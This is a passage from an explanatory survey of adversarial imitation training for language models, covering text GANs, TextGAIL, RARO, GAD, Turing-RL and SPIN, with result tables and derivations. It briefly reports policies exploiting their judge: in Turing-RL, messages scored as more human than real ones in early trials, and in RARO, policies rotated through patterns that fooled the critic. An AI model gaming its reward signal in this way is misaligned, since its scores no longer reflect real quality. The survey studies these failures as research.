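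The results also weakened the original argument for text GANs. If exposure bias were the main problem, likelihood models should do worst on long texts, but they still beat the GANs on the news sentences, the longest in the study. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. This is consistent with what Foster, Block and Misra later showed, that errors in cloning need not grow with the length of the task.

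### Metrics that missed meaning, and lucky runs

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found another fault in earlier comparisons, which was their use of BLEU. They removed whole topics from a varied set of human sentences, which should count as a serious loss of diversity, but neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU reflected it. BLEU also changed little when they deleted words at random.

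Two alternatives, the Fréchet distance and the reverse language-model score, did better. The Fréchet distance measures how far apart the collections of real and generated sentences are after each sentence is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reverse language-model score measures how well a new language model trained on the generated text predicts human text. The score is worse if the generated text lacks variety.

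The other fault was that papers reported only their best run, although GAN results depended heavily on the random starting weights. Semeniuta and colleagues gave each method up to 100 trials to find good settings, then trained it seven more times with the best settings and reported the average. The demonstrations were short human-written sentences. People rated the output from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity, and gave real sentences 4.27.

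| Model | BLEU (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Reverse score (lower is better) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one score per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, with completions | 0.213 | 0.348 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| Best LeakGAN variant by Fréchet distance | 0.210 | 0.352 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
| GAN without sampling | 0.197 | 1.464 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

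The model in the last row uses the workaround of giving the discriminator probabilities instead of sampled words. Its BLEU score was almost the same as the likelihood model's, but it produced sentences such as "the children is at a red man man white whiteing". Three of the GANs also scored better than the likelihood model on BLEU, but all of them scored worse on the Fréchet distance and the reverse score.

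The simplest SeqGAN is a partial exception, because people rated it slightly higher than the likelihood model. The difference is within the variation between runs, and the worse reverse score suggests that the gain came with a loss of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues didn't vary the temperature, so a likelihood model at a lower temperature might have done as well. By the Fréchet distance, the best GANs were those with the smallest updates after pretraining, which is close to no adversarial training.

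The human ratings in the poetry test, the dialogue comparisons and the film reviews can't settle the question either, because a rater who reads one sentence at a time won't notice that a model keeps writing similar ones. There is further evidence in MaskGAN's case. Its text was less varied than the likelihood version's and much more predictable to a language model trained on human reviews, and a lower temperature would have had both effects.

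### The defence from later work

Almost all of these GANs depended on likelihood pretraining. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which is trained without it. ScratchGAN gives each word a reward of $2D-1$ and uses very large batches to reduce noise in the policy gradient. It also regularises the discriminator so that it doesn't memorise the training text. None of 50 runs with different random starting weights collapsed.

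They also explain how adversarial training relates to likelihood training. If the reward is the density ratio $\rho/\pi$, the policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

which is exactly the likelihood update. A perfect discriminator with this reward would therefore add nothing. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that a learned discriminator may still help, because it can generalise to sentences that the training data doesn't contain.

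The results were mixed. ScratchGAN did slightly better than a likelihood model on the Fréchet distance, including across a range of temperatures, but the likelihood model appeared more diverse on other measures. On held-out news, ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154 and the likelihood model 42. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It favours likelihood models, which are trained to minimise it, but the gap is large. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable overall, while Caccia and colleagues cite their work as further evidence that likelihood training works better. The ScratchGAN paper also adds to the case against BLEU, because a model that uses only the previous four words wrote very poor sentences but scored 20.67, almost the same as real text at 20.73.

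*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) offered a better defence. Pretrained language models had by then widened the lead of likelihood training, so TextGAIL used them for both roles, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the discriminator. The discriminator compared a human text and a generated one for the same prompt. TextGAIL also replaced REINFORCE with PPO and added human texts, given a fixed reward, to the generator's training. Their share started at 30% and decreased over time.

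Raters compared outputs from TextGAIL with outputs from GPT-2 trained by maximum likelihood on the same human texts. They judged 100 pairs for each task, with five raters per pair. For this test, GPT-2 sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded its least probable words, which reduced repetition.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood model |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31% | 28% |
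| News sentences, no prompt | 44% | 44% |
| Sentence using three given words | 60% | 35% |
| Ending for a given story | 61% | 23% |

TextGAIL had a clear advantage only when there was a prompt. A temperature sweep gave similar results, except that TextGAIL also did better on captions. On both tasks with prompts, its output was more varied and closer to the human references when decoding searched for each model's most probable output, so lower entropy alone can't explain its advantage. The evidence is limited to small models and short texts.

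Training failed without PPO or without the human texts. SeqGAN's original method also failed with the same pretrained models. Replacing the pairwise discriminator with one that scored each text separately lowered both quality and diversity.

Wu and colleagues also tested what the discriminator had learned by having it choose the sensible one of two endings for stories from a different dataset. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a likelihood-trained GPT-2 that picked the ending to which it assigned the higher probability. A discriminator that started from random weights instead of RoBERTa's was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

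## Large language models rewarded by a language-model discriminator

SeqGAN's small generator learned to write from its demonstrations alone. The adversarial methods of 2025 and 2026 start from chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which already write fluently and can attempt most tasks. If such a model drafts eight replies to the same letter, some will be better than others, so a discriminator has useful differences to reward from the first training step.

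The discriminator also starts with a language model's knowledge. Without that knowledge, TextGAIL's discriminator did no better than chance on story endings. One current design, used by Damani and colleagues, copies the policy and adds a small output layer that turns a text into a score. Another prompts a language model to compare two answers and write a verdict.

The reward now covers a whole answer, whereas SeqGAN estimated a value for each word. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's score compares with those of the others in its group. This suits models that reason before they answer. The discriminator can read the answer alone, while the update also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, so the demonstrations don't have to contain any reasoning. TextGAIL mixes human texts into the generator's training, which fits less well here because, as *Learning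 to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) points out, a reasoning model would need the expert's reasoning too.

### RARO: a reward derived from likelihood

*Escaping the Verifier*, by Locke Cai, Max Ryabinin and Ivan Provilkov, introduced Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). Its starting point is the goal of SFT, which is to make the expert's answers likely. For a model that writes some reasoning $z$ before its answer $a$ to a question $q$, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

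$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q)$$

There are too many possible reasoning texts to compute this sum. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward $r(a,q)$ whose best policy would make the expert's answers as likely as possible.

The KL penalty makes this feasible, because the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a,q)}{\beta}\Big)$$

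Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ come from the KL penalty, and $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log-likelihood of an expert answer is therefore $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta-\log Z$. Adjusting the reward model changes only the last two terms, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $\nabla r/\beta$ over the policy's own answers. This gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla r]\Big)$$

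Each update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. These effects cancel when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the expert answers. Maximum likelihood training thus becomes an adversarial game between the reward model and the policy. In practice, training uses the current policy in place of $\pi^*$, because finding $\pi^*$ would take a complete training run.

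In the example with two replies, suppose the reference model sends reply A 20% of the time and the clerks send it 80% of the time. The reward then has to favour A by $\beta\log 16$. RARO sets $\beta$ to 0.001, so a reward difference of about 0.003 is enough.

### A critic that reasons and can call a tie

RARO's reward comes from a critic, a language model that reads a question and an answer, reasons in writing, and ends with the verdict "expert" or "policy". The reward $r$ is the probability that the verdict is "expert". The critic is trained to raise this probability for expert answers and lower it for the policy's answers, which makes the correct verdict more likely in both cases. A policy gradient does this if the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can therefore train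 both the critic and the policy.

Verdicts on single answers were too noisy. As the policy improves, the critic has less evidence for telling the policy's answers from human ones. In the example above, a difference of 0.003 would be lost in the noise of verdicts that are each scored 0 or 1.

Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and let it pick one or declare a tie. In mathematics the rewards are:

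| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that can't tell the answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it should pick an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. The policy also earns more from a tie than from a guessing critic. A tie therefore benefits both once the answers are equally good, whereas in the original GAN game one side's gain was always the other's loss. For poetry, the critic's tie reward is only 0.5, so a tie is no better for it than guessing. The likelihood derivation covers verdicts on single answers, so the version with pairs and ties is supported by experiments instead, including tests in which removing a component always lowered accuracy.

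In RARO, the critic and the policy are the same model with different prompts. Each training batch mixes answers with verdicts, and a weight sets how much each kind counts. On the harder mathematics task, verdicts get eight ninths of the weight. Much of the training is therefore in judging mathematics, which may itself make the model better at solving problems. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than one with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic must learn to judge before its rewards are very useful.

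### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

The experiments used Qwen2.5 chat models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematical tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the policy's poem to a human one.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
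| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The method in the third row also needs no verifier. The policy writes its reasoning, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the expert's answer.

Countdown asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. RARO taught the model to search, which brought it close to the result obtained with a verifier. In one published solution, the policy tries 19 combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6 before it reaches $48/(19-(11+6))$. The SFT model scored 40.7% whatever its token limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096.

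DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematical problems with known final answers, and Cai and colleagues used only those answers as demonstrations. RARO's lead over the best alternative without a verifier grew from 3.6 points with a 1.5B model to 8.2 with a 7B model. Training with a verifier still scored 7 to 10 points higher than RARO at every size.

These mathematical results depend on more than the demonstrations. The critic's prompt introduces it as an expert mathematics critic and instructs it to choose the correct answer, rather than the one the expert wrote. The critic can therefore draw on all the mathematics the model learned before. In a published example, it works out a double integral, gets $\pi$, and picks the answer that gives $\pi$. The labels also help, because when the policy's answer is wrong, the expert's is the correct one. When the policy is right, the two answers are usually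 equivalent, so a tie is the natural verdict. In this setting, learning to recognise the expert's answer is almost the same as learning to recognise a correct one. That would not be true of the office's letters, where a draft can differ from the clerk's reply and be just as good.

A further test supports this reading. After training, the researchers had the policy write several answers and used the critic to compare them in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.5% to 68.4%. Because all the answers came from the policy, a classifier that had learned only to identify their source would not have helped. In poetry, where the critic has no correct answer to work out, the win rate stayed at 25.0% with the tournament.

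The poetry demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each poem and later judged the results. RARO's win rate was four times that of SFT, although GPT-5 still preferred the human poem to RARO's in three comparisons out of four. No people judged the poems. Because the critic and the judge are both language models, part of the gain may reflect shared preferences. The critic's reasons can also be hard to follow, as in one published verdict that praises the winning poem for "a more static and inventive feeling".

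### GAD: imitating a stronger model from its text

Distillation trains a small student model to behave like a larger teacher. Many companies sell access to a model's text but not the probabilities behind it, so the usual approach is SFT on the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) as an alternative. Their teacher is GPT-5-Chat, so the student learns to resemble another model rather than a person.

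GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with an output layer that produces one score at the last token. For each prompt, the student writes eight responses. The discriminator compares each with the same teacher response and trains with the pairwise loss described earlier. GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Unlike RARO's critic, this discriminator writes no reasoning and receives no instructions about what to look for. Both models first warm up on the teacher's responses, and the discriminator then keeps training alongside the student.

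The experiments used 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o scored the students on 500 held-out prompts by comparing their responses with its own reference answers. On this scale, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | SFT on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
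| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat SFT for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also beat SFT on three test sets with other kinds of prompts, where SFT sometimes made the student worse. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and the two Llama models as students, GAD won seven of eight comparisons with SFT.

The largest student outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four test sets, although a perfect copy would only tie. The length of its responses may be part of the reason. On LMSYS-Chat they averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat, 319 for the student after SFT and 322 before any distillation, so adversarial training moved the student away from its teacher in length. GPT-4o was instructed to rate the level of detail, among other things, and a longer response has more room for detail. The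 SFT student also shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did. Ye and colleagues argue that SFT memorises the teacher's local wording while GAD picks up its overall style. They may be right, but we can't tell from the GPT-4o scores whether the gain came from better style or greater length.

People also compared responses for three of the five students. In almost all of these comparisons, they preferred the GAD student's response more than half the time, and preferred the response from the student before distillation or after SFT less than 30% of the time. This is good evidence that GAD improved on SFT. Only GPT-4o's evaluation supports the finding that a 14B student can match GPT-5-Chat, since people did not compare those two.

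### Why the same method did little for mathematics

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests GAD on competition problems, which, unlike chat prompts, have one right answer. The teacher is GPT-5.2-chat and the student is Qwen3-4B. The paper compares GAD with two methods in which the teacher grades the solutions. In one, the teacher gives each solution an overall score. In the other, which the paper proposes, the teacher first writes criteria by comparing its own solutions with the student's, then checks each solution against them.

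| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| GAD | 27.5% |
| Overall score from the teacher | 62.5% |
| Criteria written and checked by the teacher | 65.0% |

GAD gained 3 points and the other methods about 40. Hong and colleagues object that a discriminator reduces a whole response to one number, which doesn't show what the response lacks. This can't be the main problem, because the teacher's overall score is also one number and worked almost as well as the criteria. The gap more likely arises because GPT-5.2-chat can tell whether a solution is correct, while a discriminator built from a 4B student mostly can't. The discriminator can still learn how GPT-5.2-chat lays out a solution, but incorrect solutions can share that layout.

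The comparison puts GAD at a disadvantage because training lasted only one pass over about 17,000 problems, far less than in the original experiments. Even so, the comparison helps explain RARO's better results in mathematics. RARO's critic was also small, but it could reason through a problem before producing a judgment.

### Turing-RL: simulating a particular person

Developers test chatbots on simulated users, which should write like real people. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a particular person's next message. Real people wrote the demonstrations, which come from one dataset of chatbot conversations with participants from 75 countries and another of Reddit discussions. The policy, Qwen3-8B, receives some of the person's earlier messages, a short description of the person that another model generated from those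 messages, and the conversation so far.

Two earlier approaches rewarded the policy for matching what the person actually wrote, either in content or in probability. But the same person could have written many different things at that point. The Turing reward asks only whether a judge can tell the policy's message from the real one. The judge sees both messages and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real message is clearly the human one, 4 means that it can't tell, and 7 means that the policy's message is clearly the human one. The reward is

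$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A score of 4 receives a reward of 0.5, and a score of 5 or more receives 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the score because a message that looks much more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge, as they had seen in early trials. A separate penalty applies to messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

The judge in Turing-RL is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an off-the-shelf model about 50 times the size of the policy, and it stays fixed while the policy is trained. Turing-RL is therefore not adversarial imitation learning in the strict sense, since no discriminator learns from the policy's outputs. The judge also does not learn from the demonstrations what distinguishes them. It follows a prompt several pages long, rating each message on what it responds to, what the person would want to achieve, and style. It then subtracts points for faults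 such as sounding like an assistant. The prompt lists giveaways, including too many dashes and the phrase "You're absolutely right". Much of this reward is in effect hand-written and reflects the researchers' own ideas of how people write.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the messages, using scoring that mirrors the training reward. Turing-RL's messages scored as the most human-like on both datasets, by a wide margin on chat. GPT-5 scored little better than Qwen3-8B before training, because it tended to write long, hedged messages that read like an assistant's. The content-matching reward did not clearly improve on SFT. Turing-RL also matched the content of the real messages about as well as the model trained to do so.

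In a separate test, 360 people saw a person's earlier messages and then chose which of two new messages that person had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's message, with margins of error of 5 to 6 points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then content-matching reward | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

If imitation were perfect, people would choose the model's message half the time. On chat, SFT alone had already reached that level, so the Turing reward could not improve on it by this measure. The Turing reward's 57% was significantly higher than the other two results, but it means people found the simulator more convincing than the person it simulates. In one published example, the real user suddenly changes the subject, while every model continues with the previous topic. Readers may take the more coherent message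 for the real one, but a simulator that never changes the subject would be a worse copy of that user. On Reddit, the Turing reward improved on SFT, from 41% to 50%, but the content-matching reward did just as well.

A result near 50% can also mean that the judges find the task hard. In most conditions, Sonnet 4.6 picked out the real message at least as often as the majority of human judges, so the messages still differed in ways that many people missed.

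### SPIN: a policy that serves as its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which came up earlier in connection with GAIL, also compares demonstrations with a model's own answers, but it has no separate discriminator and no reward to maximise by trial and error. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced it. In each round, the old model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts in the dataset. A new model $\pi$ then trains to tell the demonstration $y$ from the old model's answer $y'$. Liao, Song and Lu (2026), in *DRIFT*, set out the loss:

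$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the pairwise loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ as the discriminator's score. The score comes from the same formula that RARO uses, in which the best policy for a score $f$, with a KL penalty towards the old model, is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(f/\beta)$. Solving for $f$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two answers are compared. A model trained to discriminate this way is therefore already the best policy for its own score, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

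For instance, suppose the old model gives reply A 20% of the time and reply B 80% of the time, the demonstration is A, the answer sampled from the old model is B, and $\beta=1$. At first the two models are identical and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If the new model raises A's share to 50%, A becomes 2.5 times as likely as before and B 0.625 times as likely, and the loss falls to 0.22. By the earlier result on pairwise discriminators, a perfect round with $\beta=1$ would make the new model's distribution match that of the demonstrations exactly. Real rounds fall short of this, so the new model becomes the old model for the next round.

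RARO couldn't replace its discriminator with the model's own probabilities, as SPIN does, because that requires computing the probability of each demonstration. For a model that reasons before answering, this probability is a sum over all possible reasoning, which RARO was designed to avoid computing. SPIN also gives up a possible advantage of a separate discriminator. Swamy and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning helps when judging outputs is simpler than generating them. SPIN judges outputs using the generator's own probabilities, so its discriminator can't be simpler than its generator.

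SPIN's original experiments started with Zephyr-7B, a chat model already fine-tuned on the dialogue dataset UltraChat200k. They trained it further on demonstrations it had already seen, together with 50,000 of its own answers. After one round, it did about as well as the same model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 62,000 new examples. DPO fits a policy to preference data without a reward model. After a second round, the SPIN model did better than the DPO model on most test sets.

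Liao and colleagues criticise SPIN for treating every part of an answer alike. If a draft letter gets the first three paragraphs right and the last one wrong, SPIN lowers the probability of all four. Their variant finds the longest sequence of tokens shared by the demonstration and the draft, removes it from both, and compares only what remains. They report improvements of up to 16% in summarising chat dialogues.

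### Human and model demonstrators

Papers often call the demonstrations "expert" or "human" without much distinction. Liao and colleagues, for example, describe SPIN as a contest between human and model responses, but SPIN's demonstrations came from UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT.

| Method and task | Demonstrator | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| RARO, Countdown | GPT-5 | A program |
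| RARO, DeepMath | The dataset's reference answers | A program |
| RARO, poetry | Published poets | GPT-5 |
| GAD, chat responses | GPT-5-Chat, and Qwen2.5-14B in one test | GPT-4o and people |
| Turing-RL, chat and Reddit messages | Real users | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people |
| SPIN, chat responses | ChatGPT | Standard test sets |

Only the poems and the users' messages came from people. GPT-5 preferred the human poem in 75% of comparisons, while people preferred the real chat message in only 43%. The two tasks differed in both the judge and the amount of text being judged. A chat message is often a single sentence, which gives a judge little evidence that a model wrote it. A poem has many lines, and a model can fall short of a published poet in any of them. A simulator that passes for a person over one message may therefore still be easy to recognise over a whole conversation.

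## Why training is unstable and what steadies it

RARO and GAD lose most of their lead over supervised fine-tuning without precautions that have little to do with the reward formula. RARO keeps an archive of every answer the policy has written, and GAD gives both of its models a warm-up before they compete. These precautions matter because adversarial training can break down in several ways. The discriminator can become so good at detecting generated outputs that they all get nearly the same score. The reward also changes after every policy update, so the policy can overshoot. And a discriminator that trains only on recent outputs forgets older ones, which lets the policy return to them.

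### A discriminator that wins completely

Training the discriminator until it stops improving before each policy update fails for images, even though the formulas for a perfect discriminator suggest doing so. Arjovsky and Bottou showed why by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes over its data, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy approached 100%, sometimes within 50 steps. This happened even with the generator that had trained longest, whose pictures were already very good.

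Their explanation is geometric. A picture with thousands of pixels is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but realistic pictures fill only a thin surface in that space, like a sheet of paper in a room. The generator's pictures lie on another thin surface, because the generator makes them from a much shorter list of random numbers. Two sheets of paper in a room may cross along a line, but they almost never coincide over an area. A discriminator can therefore separate nearly all the points on one sheet from nearly all those on the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then has its maximum value, $\log 2$, whether the sheets are a metre or a millimetre apart, so it doesn't fall as the generator's sheet moves closer to the realistic one.

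An image generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output, but a perfect discriminator's output is flat around every generated picture, so the gradient there is zero. Under the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly as the discriminator improved, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps. When the generator was trained to maximise $\log D$ instead, its gradients grew larger and noisier, and the updates made the pictures visibly worse.

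These theorems don't apply directly to a policy gradient, which uses the discriminator's score and not its slope. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so in theory its distribution always overlaps with the clerks'. But the discriminator trains on a limited number of letters, and one reliable giveaway is enough to tell the model's letters from the clerks'. If all eight drafts of a reply open with "I hope this letter finds you well", they may each get a $D$ of about 0.001, whatever the rest of the letter is like. Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, then leaves almost nothing, and dividing by the group's spread may only magnify noise.

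Arjovsky and Bottou steady training by adding random noise to both the real and the generated pictures. The noise thickens the surfaces on which the two sets lie until they overlap, so the discriminator becomes less certain as the generated pictures get closer to the real ones. Adding noise doesn't work for words, so text methods need other ways to keep the generator and discriminator evenly matched.

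### Overshooting and forgetting

The reward has to change as the policy learns. If it stayed fixed with reply A scoring higher than reply B, the policy would keep shifting towards A until it produced only A, although the clerks send B 20% of the time. Training becomes unstable when the policy changes a lot before the discriminator is updated. The table shows the scores from a perfect discriminator, refitted to each policy.

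| Policy | D for reply A | D for reply B | Next update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 80% B | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| All A | 0.44 | 1.00 | B |
| All B | 1.00 | 0.17 | A |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

A policy that starts at 20% and takes small steps, with a refit after each one, climbs to 80% and stops. A policy that jumps all the way to A finds that the refitted discriminator gives A only 0.44, because the policy now overuses it, and gives B a perfect score. If the policy then jumps to B, the scores reverse and it jumps back. Each update follows the current reward correctly, yet the policy never settles. PPO's limit on the size of an update and the KL penalty both help to prevent this. (In practice the policy must still write an occasional B, or it would never discover that B's reward has risen.)

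Cycles get worse when the discriminator forgets old faults. Suppose the policy stops using the phrase "I hope this letter finds you well" early in training. Fifty rounds later, neither the clerks' letters nor the recent drafts contain it. The formula for the best discriminator, $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, is then 0/0 for letters that open this way, so training no longer constrains their score. That score can drift upwards as the discriminator's weights change to catch newer faults. The policy can then earn reward by using the phrase again, until the discriminator relearns that clerks don't write it.

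### What happens to RARO without its safeguards

Cai and colleagues saw such cycling in RARO. To prevent it, they take half of the critic's training pairs from the archive of past answers and the other half from the current batch. They then removed one component at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4% |
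| No tie verdict | 38.6% |
| Critic judges single answers, not pairs | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |
| No archive of past answers | 35.4% |

SFT scored 35.7% with this model, so RARO without the archive did no better than SFT. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the effects of using separate models and of removing ties could be chance. The three larger drops are more convincing.

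Without the archive, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the policy was rotating through patterns that each fooled the critic for a while. Eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, so every answer got the same reward and learning stopped. The critic that didn't reason also ended up labeling everything a tie, presumably because it couldn't tell good mathematics from bad without working through it. A critic that forgets earlier patterns, or that can't judge the answers in the first place, can therefore produce the same flat reward as a discriminator that separates human from generated outputs perfectly.

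Ties don't necessarily stop the policy from learning. In the full method, the critic settled at about 70% ties after 150 steps, and its other verdicts gave the policy enough to learn from. The exact reward for a tie mattered little. When Cai and colleagues varied the critic's tie reward between 0.52 and 0.60, accuracy on validation problems stayed between 40.7% and 42.0%. Pairs were meant to steady the policy's reward, which fluctuated much more in the version without them.

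These safeguards did not steady training on every task. When the 7B model learned to write poems, the rewards of both the policy and the critic kept oscillating. The score on validation prompts also oscillated, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect several equally good styles of poetry. The oscillation could also be the cycle from the table above, with two styles in place of two replies.

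Oscillation also makes the final model's quality depend on when a run stops. For each method, Cai and colleagues kept the saved model with the best validation performance, which for mathematics means checking answers against known solutions. So although RARO trains without a verifier, they used one to choose the final model. A team with no outside measure of quality would have to guess which saved model to keep.

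### Warming up both models

GAD's warm-up lasts one pass over the data. The student trains on GPT-5-Chat's responses by SFT, while the discriminator learns to tell those responses from the student's. Ye and colleagues left out each half in turn with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. GPT-4o scored the results:

| Training | Prompts like those in training | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
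| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

A student that skips the warm-up still writes very differently from GPT-5-Chat, so the discriminator tells their outputs apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt performance more, leaving the student slightly worse than one trained with SFT alone. The layer that produces the discriminator's score starts out untrained on the task, so its early rewards are arbitrary and more likely to make a student that already writes well worse than better.

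Orsini and colleagues found the same thing in simulated robots. Policies that started from behaviour cloning instead of random weights usually got worse quickly, because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards were still untrained. Overall, starting from behaviour cloning helped very little.

Using a larger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing the 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered a 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14B discriminator lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 50.5, though the second difference is small. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discriminator and student should be evenly matched.

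### Mixing old outputs into the discriminator's training

GAD's discriminator trains only on responses from the current student. Ma and colleagues at Meta AI changed only this part of the method. They keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's response and a response from the student at the time. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no extra compute. The student still learns only from its own fresh responses.

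The pool changes the reward because the discriminator now compares the demonstrations with a mixture of current and older outputs, and this mixture replaces $\pi$ in the density ratio. In the example with two replies, suppose the current policy sends A 20% of the time, but the drafts in the pool are half A and half B. With equal weights, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B. The gap between the two rewards is then $\log 7.43\approx 2.01$, compared with 2.77 without the pool. The reward still favours A, but less strongly, so one unusual batch has less influence on the policy.

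The pool steadies training but also biases the reward. Suppose the policy reaches 80% A while the pool is still half and half. The policy now matches the clerks exactly, so both replies should earn the same reward. But the mixture of current and pooled replies is only 65% A, so A still earns 0.77 more than B, and the policy overshoots. Ma and colleagues proved that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than it adds bias, but they assumed this condition and did not measure it. Their pool should keep the bias small, since it covers only about the last 16 updates in a run of 748. For the same reason, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of a fault that disappeared 100 updates ago, as it can with RARO's full archive.

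Three language models judged the results on four sets of chat prompts. The table gives averages over the four sets. A score of 50 means on par with a reference answer, and scores can be compared only within a row.

| Student | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
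| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

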